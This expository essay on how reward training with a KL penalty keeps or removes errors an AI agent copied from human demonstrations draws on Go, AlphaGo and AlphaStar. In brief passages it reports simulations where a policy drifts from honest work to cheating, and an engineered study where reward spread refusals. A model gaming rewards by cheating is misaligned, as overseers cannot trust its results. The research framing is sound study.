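Suppose reward training runs until the policy stops improving, with a KL penalty of weight $b$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward minus $b$ times the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0).$$

$\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the actions that the new policy takes. The best policy is

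$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as $b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

This is the same formula as for cultural choice, with $J = 1$ and $\beta = 1/b$. The penalized policy gives popularity the same weight as unbiased copying does, and a weak penalty has the same effect as letting human learners see clearly what works.

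Now suppose the clone makes an error with probability 0.9 and takes the correct action with probability 0.1. Training multiplies the odds in favor of the correct action by $e^{\Delta/b}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. The error stays the likelier of the two unless

$$\Delta > b \ln 9 \approx 2.2\,b.$$

| Penalty weight $b$ | Gap needed for the correct action to overtake | Correct action's final probability, gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 |
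|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

If rewards run from 0 for failure to 1 for success, the gap cannot reach the 1.10 needed when $b = 0.5$. The error then remains the more likely action however long training lasts, even if it always fails and the correct action always succeeds. With $b = 0.1$, a gap of 0.22 is enough to make the correct action more likely than the error, but pushing the error below 1 percent takes a gap of 0.68.

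In the braking example, where late braking earns 0.9 and early braking earns 1, the clone brakes early 30 percent of the time. Training with $b = 0.1$ would raise this to 54 percent, while training with $b = 0.5$ would raise it only to 34 percent. When accidents are rare, a dangerous habit lowers average reward only slightly, so even a moderate penalty can preserve it.

The threshold matters more when the developer runs the agent at a temperature of 0. An error with a final probability of 0.55 will then appear every time, while one with a probability of 0.45 will never appear. Training can therefore seem to have failed completely in one agent and succeeded completely in another, even though their policies are nearly the same. Anyone who measures retention should report the temperature, and preferably the probabilities too.

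The required gap grows slowly as the correct action becomes rarer in the clone. At odds of 99 to 1 against the correct action, the gap must exceed 4.6$b$, and at a million to one, it must exceed 13.8$b$. With $b = 0.1$, these thresholds are 0.46 and 1.38.

When there are only two actions, any positive gap makes the error less common than it was in the clone. With three, a mediocre action can become more common as a worse one becomes less common. Suppose the clone has a 0.6 probability of using a mediocre method that earns 0.5, a 0.05 probability of using the best method, which earns 1, and a 0.35 probability of using a method that always fails. With $b = 0.5$, reward training raises the probability of the mediocre method to 0.69 and that of the best method to 0.16. It has amplified an inherited error while raising the average reward from 0.35 to 0.50. With $b = 0.1$, the probability of the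 mediocre method falls to 0.07.

An agent can stay close to human behavior and still become stronger. Jacob and colleagues combined clones in chess and Go with a search through possible continuations, and kept the search close to the clone with a setting that works much like $b$ (the search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly). With some settings, the combined agent beat the clone in more than 90 percent of games and also predicted human moves better than the clone did. For strong chess players, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, then fell to 52.4 when the search was least constrained. The clone evidently made some mistakes that its demonstrators had not, and correcting those made its play both stronger and more like human play.

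### Why a common action can outrun a better one

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the end of training and leaves out how the policy gets there. Evolutionary game theory has a standard description of such changes, the *replicator equation*, in which each action grows in proportion to its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it as

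$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,A(a),$$

where $\dot\pi(a)$ is the rate of change of the action's probability and $A(a)$ is its advantage. With fixed rewards, the policy after time $t$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)t}$. This is the penalized policy with $b = 1/t$. Under the replicator equation, then, stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. Two units of training without any penalty leave exactly the errors that endless training with $b = 0.5$ would leave.

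Most reward training doesn't follow the replicator equation. It uses some version of *policy gradient*, an algorithm that adjusts a score for each action in whatever direction increases the average reward, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Hennes and colleagues show that the score of each action changes in proportion to $\pi(a)A(a)$, and not to $A(a)$ alone. The action's own frequency thus enters twice:

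$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\Big[\pi(a)A(a) - \sum_c \pi(c)^2 A(c)\Big].$$

For the three methods above, the average reward is 0.35, and the two equations give these initial growth rates, as a percentage of each action's current probability per unit of time:

| Method | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Replicator | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, mediocre | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +15% | +7.7% |
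| Rare, best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.65 | +65% | +2.0% |
| Failing | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | −35% | −13.5% |

Under the replicator equation, the best method immediately begins to catch up with the mediocre one. Under policy gradient, it falls further behind at first because it starts out one-twelfth as common, even though its advantage is more than four times as large. As the failing method disappears, the average reward approaches 0.5, the mediocre method's advantage shrinks to nothing, and the best method starts to gain. By then the mediocre method has reached about 86 percent, compared with a peak of 69 percent under the replicator equation. With the same learning rate, the best method takes about nine times as long to overtake it.

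Hennes and colleagues showed this slowness in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the policy-gradient player had almost stopped playing tails, and this low probability slowed its return to tails. The researchers then added a third action that always lost. The policy-gradient player's shortfall against the best single action in hindsight now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, stayed constant. A clone that has learned a human habit very thoroughly is in a similar position when the reward favors something else.

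They also proposed an algorithm that removes the extra weighting with a one-line change. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes a drawback. In practice an algorithm learns only about the actions it samples, so it has to enlarge the update for a rare action to make up for how seldom it occurs, twentyfold if its probability is 0.05. In ordinary policy gradient the extra weighting cancels this correction, but the replicator version keeps it, which makes its updates noisier.

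Both depend partly on luck in sampling. If an algorithm compares eight attempts at a time, an action with a probability of 0.05 is missing from about two-thirds of the comparisons. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a set of simulations by the AI safety research group Geodesic, includes runs that start from the same policy, which is equally likely to choose either of two equally good actions. Different runs end up favoring different actions, depending on which one came up early. Larger batches of attempts and smaller updates reduce this variation. Early luck matters in the same way when people copy a few prestigious teachers.

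### Five conditions under which an error survives

The formulas imply that an inherited error can survive reward training if the penalty is strong, if the clone rarely or never takes the better action, if the error doesn't lower the reward, if the error is tied to behavior that earns reward, or if training is too short. Several of these conditions can hold at once, but each responds to a different change in training, so experiments can often distinguish them.

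With a strong penalty, the error should settle at a stable rate that further training doesn't change. Repeating the training with a smaller $b$ should lower that rate, and the formula gives the size of the drop if the clone's probabilities and the difference in reward are known. If the error stays at the same rate with no penalty, something other than the penalty is causing it to persist.

Missing coverage is different because no setting of the penalty helps. Both growth equations multiply by the action's current probability, so an action that starts at zero stays there. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the same point about traits, meaning any measurable property of an agent's behavior: if no available action displays a trait, the trait can't spread, however well it would go with reward. For practical purposes an action that appears once in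 a million attempts is also missing. To diagnose this, one can sample the clone many times and look for the better action. If it never appears, adding demonstrations of it should do more good than additional reward training. (A neural network can sometimes acquire an action it never sampled by learning related ones, which the equations leave out.)

A reward may also fail to reflect an error, as when a chatbot earns a point for a correct final answer even if it made a false statement on the way. Two behaviors then earn the same reward although one is worse. The replicator equation and the penalty formula both leave the ratio of their frequencies unchanged, but policy gradient changes it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under policy gradient, when several options share the highest reward and others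 earn less, the more common of the best options keeps increasing relative to the less common.

Suppose a clone reaches the right answer by a sloppy method 60 percent of the time and by a careful method 30 percent of the time, and fails the remaining 10 percent. By the time policy gradient has reduced failures to 1 percent, the sloppy method has risen to 79 percent and the careful one has fallen to 20 percent. Training has amplified the more common method even though both earn the same reward. This is the closest reward training comes to conformist transmission, and it implies that habits that don't affect reward should grow if they were already common and shrink if they were rare. The change slows greatly once failures are rare, because little advantage is left to drive it.

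An error can spread even when the reward counts against it, if it usually occurs together with something the reward favors. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that one can read from the agent's output, the equation is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

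Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is how strongly a particular output shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. Training raises the probability of well-rewarded outputs, so it also tends to raise any trait that is more common among them, whether or not the trait contributed to the reward.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then measured how much wrong suggestions changed the model's answers. When the suggestions in training had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence. When they had been right 50 percent of the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed nearly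 every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 percent, two of three did. A model trained without suggestions got 99 percent of the questions right, so the arithmetic could be learned. Following a suggestion probably worked better than guessing among four options from the start, while arithmetic helped only after the model had learned it. If so, training favored a mediocre method over a better one because the mediocre one worked sooner.

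Barzdukas and colleagues tied an error to a reward more deliberately. They trained a language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. Reward training on the A questions made the model answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40 percent to zero, although they were the same questions with a different label. Accuracy on the A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, although it should have roughly doubled if Alice went from giving half the answers to giving all of them. The researchers attribute the smaller rise to measuring accuracy at a temperature of 0, which exaggerated small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 1, accuracy did double, from 30 to 60 percent. Because the researchers built the connection between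 answering and refusing themselves, the result shows that reward can spread a harmful behavior in this way, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

How long a tied error lasts depends on whether the agent ever performs the rewarded behavior without it. In a hypothetical game, strong play wins 70 percent of the time, strong play with a bad habit wins 65 percent, and weak play without the habit wins 40 percent. The clone starts out playing these with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Under the replicator equation, the habit first spreads from 45 percent of play to about 79 percent, because most strong play includes it. Strong play without the habit then slowly takes over, and after 100 units of time the habit is down to 6 percent. If the clone had never played strongly without the habit, the habit would have risen toward 100 percent and stayed there.

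The same example shows the effect of too little training. Reward training has amplified the habit after 15 units but removed it after 100. An error that persists only for lack of training should therefore still be changing when training ends, possibly after an initial rise, while an error under a strong penalty has stopped changing. More training isn't always better by the developer's standards, because the policy keeps moving toward higher reward after the unwanted errors are gone. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work on a task earns 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to do honest work and only later shifts to cheating.

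Researchers have only recently begun to measure these pressures in large models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups and models. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, used a simplified model to argue that training on more varied tasks favors ways of thinking that help on many of them, such as reasoning about how to get a high score. If so, the number and variety of tasks should also matter for copied errors. A human habit that helps on most tasks could spread to the few where it does harm, while a habit that helps on only one task would be less likely to spread.

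### Where the comparison with culture breaks down

People can choose whom to copy, but an optimizer using policy gradient multiplies each action's frequency by its advantage, so a common action with a below-average reward declines faster because it is common. Conformity can spread a harmful practice once enough people follow it. A policy with two actions and no penalty has no such tipping point, because the better action becomes more likely from any starting probability above zero. This may happen very slowly, though. When the better action has a probability of 0.01, its odds grow at about a fiftieth of the rate the replicator equation gives. An error that looks permanent, like a human tradition, may just be changing too slowly for anyone to notice within one training run.

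A policy also differs from a population in how it keeps rare practices. If 1 percent of a thousand people follow a practice, ten people keep it going every day, and others can watch them. If a policy gives an action a probability of 0.01, the action appears only when the policy happens to sample it, and the chance of that happening at least once in eight attempts is about 8 percent. People in different villages can also keep different practices for generations, so a practice that disappears in one village can return from another, whereas a single policy has no separate group from which to recover a lost action.

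All of a policy's actions depend on a shared set of parameters, so rewarding a model for one kind of answer can change answers of another kind. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how reward training narrows the strategies of language models, expresses this effect in an equation. The change in the probability of one output includes a contribution from the reward on every other output, weighted by how strongly the parameters link the two. Reward training may therefore spread either a correction or an error to situations that the reward never tested.

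The equations in this section also assume fixed rewards, whereas an agent gets better at what it practices. *Physics of RL* includes this effect by letting each way of solving a task improve faster the more often the agent uses it. A common method might improve from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.8 before the agent has seriously tried a rarer method that could have reached 1. Practice then makes the common method more likely to persist by shrinking the difference in reward. Practice can also favor the rarer method if that method is easier to improve. The essay acknowledges that its assumptions may be unrealistic, and experiments on each task are needed to determine which effect dominates.

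The KL penalty has no obvious human counterpart. People copy their contemporaries, whose behavior changes, while the penalty usually holds an agent to a fixed pretrained policy. Temperature also differs from human conformity, because it normally acts only when the agent chooses an action, so its effect doesn't build up over generations. It would build up if developers trained a new clone on the agent's own low-temperature output. At a temperature of 0.5, a habit that people show 70 percent of the time would appear 84 percent of the time in the first agent and 97 percent of the time in a clone of that agent sampled at the same temperature.

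## Go: human openings, and a program that never saw them

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. Professionals have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can follow a habit as it spreads from player to player. DeepMind also trained some Go programs on human games and others without them. The records and programs help researchers tell whether professionals shared a move because it was good or because they had copied one another.

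### How professionals took up an opening move

Black usually begins near a corner, either on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, or on the neighboring 3-4 point. In *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014) studied how this choice spread, using 31,137 professional games from 1956 to 2009 in which 207 players took Black. The 4-4 opening rose to 78 percent of games in 1977, fell back, and reached 82 percent in 1996.

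They trace the first rise to one player, Takemiya Masaki, who took up the 4-4 opening in 1968 and used it in all but 6 of his 520 recorded games as Black. Over the next five years he won 64 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for Black players in general. This difference is weak evidence for the move, because luck alone typically shifts a win rate by about three points even over 200 games.

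The 4-4 opening did well in the early 1970s, probably because White players had not yet worked out how to answer it. In the late 1960s, nearly 80 percent of them gave the same reply in an adjacent corner. By 1977 only about 30 percent did, and two newer replies were winning more often. The 4-4 then began to win less often than the 3-4, and players used it less. So an opening can become an error because opponents find a better answer. The growth equations leave out this effect because their rewards are fixed.

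To compare copying with personal experience, Beheim and colleagues modeled the probability $p$ that a player opens on the 4-4 point:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma y + \kappa q + \eta r + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the share of the player's own games in the previous two years that opened there, $y$ is the same share for all professionals, and $q$ and $r$ measure how well the opening did for that player and for everyone. The remaining terms cover factors such as the opponent's record. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ vary across players and ages, and $\gamma$ also rises with $r$, so a move's popularity counts for more when the move has been winning.

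The average player's weight on their own use of the 4-4 point was 2.24, and their weight on other players' use was 2.35, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the player and everyone else have each used the 4-4 point in 50 percent of games, the player opens there 53.2 percent of the time. Raising the player's own share to 60 percent increases that to 58.7 percent, and raising everyone else's share instead increases it to 59.0 percent. If the opening also wins 10 percentage points more often than its rival, the figure is 61.4 percent by Beheim and colleagues' count, or about 66 percent with the separate effect of success they estimated.

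Individuals differed a great deal. Lee Sedol, a South Korean world champion, followed the trend closely, while Takemiya almost ignored it. Players aged 14 to 18 depended most on what others were doing, and reliance on personal experience peaked at age 27.

These results don't establish conformist transmission in the strict sense. Near an even split, a 10-point rise in a move's popularity would have to raise a conformist's use of it by more than 10 points, and here use rose by about 6. However, the model holds the player's own recent habits fixed, and those may come from earlier copying. Beheim and colleagues also can't tell whether professionals copied successful moves or successful players. They warn that if players copy moves that merely correlate with success, useless or even harmful habits can spread.

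*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example that looks more like prestige-biased transmission. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a certain eighth move was becoming popular and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. His prestige could have had this effect whether or not he was right.

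### AlphaGo: a clone inside a search

The first version of AlphaGo learned from games on KGS, an online Go server. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. These players were strong, but most were not professionals. In 35 percent of the games, one side started with extra stones as a handicap, so some of the copied moves suited conditions that don't arise in an even match.

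The clone's most probable move matched the human move in 57.0 percent of positions it had not trained on. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained an earlier clone that reached 55 percent, and reported that a 6-dan human predicts experts' moves about as well as that clone did. Strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect clone would fall well short of 100 percent.

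Small gains in accuracy at predicting human moves made the clone much stronger. A version with 54.6 percent accuracy won 36 percent of its games against one with 55.4 percent, while a version with 55.9 percent won 67 percent against the same opponent. This suggests that many of the clones' losses came from their own blunders rather than copied human errors, which a more faithful copy should still make.

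Reward training then started from the clone. The program played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It updated its policy by policy gradient without a KL penalty. This took one day, compared with three weeks for the cloning. The resulting policy beat the clone in more than 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. The earlier clone from 2014 had won 11 percent against Pachi. Better copying probably accounts for much of the improvement, since AlphaGo's own clone won about 55 percent, though in a separate tournament with somewhat different settings.

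AlphaGo did not simply play the moves that this policy preferred. It searched through possible continuations, and at each step examined the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the move so far, on a scale from −1 to 1. $P(a)$ is the probability a policy gives the move, $N$ is the number of simulations run from the position, $n(a)$ is how many of them tried this move, and $c$ is a constant, set to 5. Silver and colleagues got better results using the clone for $P$ than using the policy that had beaten it, presumably, they write, because people consider a variety of promising moves while reward training concentrates on the single best one. But a network trained on the stronger policy's games judged positions better than one trained on the clone's.

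The human data therefore mainly determined which moves AlphaGo examined first, and reward had more influence on how it judged them. For an untried move to which the clone gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, the second term is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. With enough simulations, the search will examine any move whose probability is above zero, so a human habit can delay the discovery of a better move but can't prevent it unless the clone gives that move a probability of zero.

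AlphaGo's most famous move came in March 2016, in the second game of its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. Its 37th move placed a stone unusually far from the edge, at a stage when players traditionally secured territory along the sides. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move.

### Master and Zero

In 2017 DeepMind reported on two stronger programs. AlphaGo Master began with human games and then trained by self-play, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave these ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games:

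| Program | Began with human games | Hand-designed inputs and rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | 5,185 |

Zero's 327-point rating lead over Master implies an expected win rate of about 87 percent. Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match with two hours of thinking time per player.

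Master and Zero differed in more than their use of human games, so comparing them doesn't show that human games held Master back. Master received hand-designed information about each position, such as whether a move would capture stones, while Zero received only the stones on the board and the recent moves. Master also used *rollouts*, in which a fast, crude policy plays a position out to the end to estimate who is winning. In the 2016 program, this fast policy was cloned from human players, and reward training never corrected it. If Master used the same one, human habits could still have affected its estimates, however well self-play had corrected its main network. Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games, but Silver and colleagues (2017) don't say how long Master trained, so training time may also have differed.

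The conditions for retaining human errors also give some reason to doubt that Master's main network kept many of them. Its self-play used the same algorithm as Zero's, which doesn't penalize departures from human play. The algorithm also mixes 25 percent random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, which gives neglected moves a chance to appear. A clean test would train one program twice, once from human games and once from random play, with identical inputs, network and training time. The 2017 paper doesn't include this comparison.

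Zero's 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee is even weaker evidence against human data. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same Zero games, a more modern design added over 600 rating points, and combining move choice and position judgment in one network added about 600 more. These two changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final Zero.

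The paper compares Zero with a clone of the same design trained on the KGS games. Zero became stronger than the clone within 24 hours, but the clone remained better at predicting professionals' moves. It predicted 54.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 49.0 percent for Zero after three days and 51.3 percent for a larger Zero trained for longer. There is no figure for Master, so it isn't known whether Master still played more like a human than Zero did.

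After training on 28 million human positions, the clone predicted professional moves only three percentage points more accurately than Zero, which had never seen a human position. The clone had learned mostly from amateur games, and its accuracy on those was higher, at 60.4 percent. Much of what professionals play evidently follows from the rules rather than from custom. Zero's evaluations of positions also predicted the winners of professional games with less error than the clone's did.

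Learning without human games also had gaps. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much as human beginners do. It also learned surprisingly late about ladders, long sequences of threatened captures that are among the first things people learn.

Recent superhuman Go programs learn without human games, according to Beheim. Brinkmann and colleagues describe KataGo, which researchers often use to judge human play, as an open-source variant of AlphaGo Zero. Because these programs have no copying stage, they can't inherit human opening habits, though self-play may lead them to the same moves.

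### Which human openings were errors?

In 118,348 human Go games from 1600 to 2024, Beheim found a burst of change in the first two moves around 2018, but the rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. The main families of openings survived, and no major new ones appeared. These records suggest something less dramatic than the verdict of Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, who said after losing to Master in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Beheim argues that programs that taught themselves have converged with human openings. Since he excluded games involving programs, his Go data support this only indirectly, in that players who study with such programs still use the old openings.

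The programs departed from human convention mostly after the first moves. For example, one standard corner sequence that professionals commonly played begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point, inside a corner that the opponent has started to claim. After 47 hours of training, Zero played this sequence more than any other, but it later switched to a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Beheim quotes the professional player Shibano, who wrote in 2022 that standard moves were disappearing as players took up techniques invented by AI.

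None of this proves that the old sequences were errors. Even move 37 shows only that an unusual move worked in one game. A program can favor one of two equally good sequences, as in simulations where early luck decides which action the program ends up favoring. Professionals may also have dropped a sequence because a famous program avoided it, just as they dropped the move that Go Seigen criticized.

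Measuring how much each human move reduces the chance of winning gives better evidence. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after a professional's move and after the move the program would have chosen. Across 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, the chance of winning was lower after the human move by an average of 3.5 percentage points and a median of 1.7.

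Professionals later learned to make moves that lost less by the program's estimate, so at least some better moves had been within human reach. The evidence is therefore much stronger that professionals shared errors in the early part of the game than that any particular corner sequence was one of them. A small loss estimated by the program might reflect a quirk of its evaluation, or the move it rates best might be best only for a player who can follow it up with superhuman accuracy. In the second case, the human move would not count as an error, because a human had no real alternative in the program's move.

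### How professionals changed after 2016

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended this measurement to 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. As measured by KataGo, the quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply.

Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

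Professionals could have produced this pattern by memorizing the program's moves. To check, Shin and colleagues (2023) set aside the 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 practically every game had reached a position the players could not have memorized. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Players therefore seem to have learned something more general than a list of moves, though memorization probably helped in the first few moves.

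Shin and colleagues (2020) found that the Korean professionals improved after open-source programs appeared in 2017, but not in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. AlphaGo showed only its moves, whereas the open-source programs also let players see estimated winning chances and ask what would happen after other moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that seeing a program's reasoning matters more than seeing its moves. But players could also practice with the new programs as much as they liked, so the benefit may have come partly from more feedback.

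*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps to rule out better training in general as the reason professionals improved. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while other professionals did. The same review cites a study in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones, which fits the 2014 finding that the youngest professionals pay most attention to what others are playing.

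Human play seems to have been improving before this, but slowly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of games in which players increasingly chose the same moves as a self-taught program, with a steep rise after 2017. A long, slow rise is compatible with flat quality since 1950 if most of the early progress came before 1950, or if professionals matched the program's moves more often while their other moves got no better.

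### What choosing strong demonstrators removes

DeepMind trained its program to copy only highly ranked players. This resembles prestige-biased transmission because the learner chooses whom to copy and then copies everything they do. A rating is more reliable than prestige because it is based on results rather than other people's respect, but it still doesn't show which of a player's habits led to the wins.

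Suppose 40 percent of all players but only 2 percent of strong ones make a certain beginner's mistake, while 80 percent of both groups play the same inferior corner sequence. A model trained to copy the strong players will make the beginner's mistake 2 percent of the time and play the inferior sequence 80 percent of the time. By the Price equation, choosing demonstrators by rating changes how common a habit is only to the extent that the habit correlates with rating. An error that everyone makes doesn't show up in ratings, because both players in every rated game make it. It starts to lower a player's rating only when some opponents stop making it or learn to punish it.

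The professional records support the second half of this prediction. Between 1950 and 2016, professionals studied the games of the strongest players of their time, and tournaments rewarded winning. Yet the quality of their early moves barely rose until they could learn from a program outside this tradition, and then it rose within a few years. An agent trained in 2015 to copy only the best professionals would still have learned the errors they shared.

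The first half of the claim, that selection removes beginners' mistakes, is plausible but has less direct support. Testing it would require training one clone on weak players and another on strong players, then counting the same mistakes in each. The Maia chess clones come closest to this test, but they improved much less from one rating range to the next than the players they copied. Choosing better demonstrators can therefore remove some copied mistakes but still leave the clone with blunders of its own. AlphaGo reduced such blunders through self-play and search.

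## StarCraft and Diplomacy: agents held close to human play on purpose

DeepMind's Go programs could depart from human play without penalty. In the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy, designers penalized such departures, and their agents became stronger. In StarCraft, the penalty kept the agent practicing many different strategies. In Diplomacy, it helped the agent work with people. But a KL penalty discourages changes to any habit of the pretrained policy, useful or not, so these agents may also have kept human errors.

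### How AlphaStar used human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

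AlphaStar was first trained to copy 971,000 games by players in the top 22 percent, and then 16,000 winning games at ratings above 6,200. The resulting clone had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84 percent of players. This was still about 2,500 points below the players it had copied last, so many of its losses must have come from blunders it had not copied from them.

Reward training started from this clone and gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A KL penalty kept the policy near the clone throughout. The researchers also had the agent imitate particular human games. They summarized each game by its *build order* (the first 20 buildings and units a player made) and what appeared later, and gave the agent extra reward for matching the summary. The agent sometimes trained without a summary and played its rated games without one.

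Vinyals and colleagues explain the need for human data with an example. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it will lose more often at first, so reward training will make it abandon them before it learns to use them well. A penalty for departing from the clone prevents this. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a strategy that the clone uses 5 percent of the time, and that currently earns 0.5 less than the alternative, settles at about 2 percent instead of disappearing. The agent can then keep practicing the strategy, but one that never improves also stays at about 2 percent.

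### What happened without the human data

To measure what each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar that left some of those uses out. On the rating scale used below, a program that never acts is at zero, the game's own "very easy" opponent is at 418 and its "elite" opponent is at 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reward training without human data | 149 |
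| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reward training | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and human build orders | 1,540 |

AlphaStar trained without human data was weaker than the easiest opponent, although AlphaGo Zero had become superhuman starting from random play. Starting AlphaStar from a clone, an agent trained to copy human games, avoided this failure. Reward training then added only 84 Elo points to the clone's rating, compared with 464 when a penalty discouraged the agent from departing from the clone's play.

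A penalty can't raise the highest reward an agent could earn, because an agent without the penalty could adopt the same policy. The penalty must therefore have helped by changing what the agent learned during training, as in the example of the air units. The training runs were also fairly short and used one map and only Protoss players. In a longer run, the penalty might limit how well the agent plays.

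The choice of opponents also favored versions trained on human data. Vinyals and colleagues rated each version against agents from AlphaStar's own training and agents that had learned selected strategies, such as attacking early with flying units. An agent that had never faced humanlike strategies was likely to do badly against these opponents, even if it played well against copies of itself.

A small independent study, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), compared three ways of stabilizing reward training in StarCraft II. Two used a KL penalty, and the third mixed in further training on human games. The agent without the penalty developed the most unusual strategy, apparently because nothing kept its own play close to the clone's.

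### Human habits that AlphaStar may have kept

AlphaStar could select any set of units on the map with a single command, which people can't do as flexibly. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it doesn't seem to take advantage of this, because of what it learned from human games. If selecting units more freely would win more games, AlphaStar inherited an error by copying players who couldn't do so. But the evidence is the impression of a professional player on the team, and nobody measured how the habit affected AlphaStar's win rate.

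AlphaStar may also have inherited redundant clicking. StarCraft players often repeat a command several times to no effect, and Boing Boing published a commentator's conjecture that an early version of AlphaStar clicked at superhuman speed because it had been unable to unlearn this habit. The final version's action counts allow a rough check, because StarCraft II reports both a player's total actions per minute and a count that leaves out redundant commands. By these counts, about 30 to 35 percent of the human opponents' actions were redundant, depending on in-game race, compared with 9 to 19 percent of AlphaStar's.

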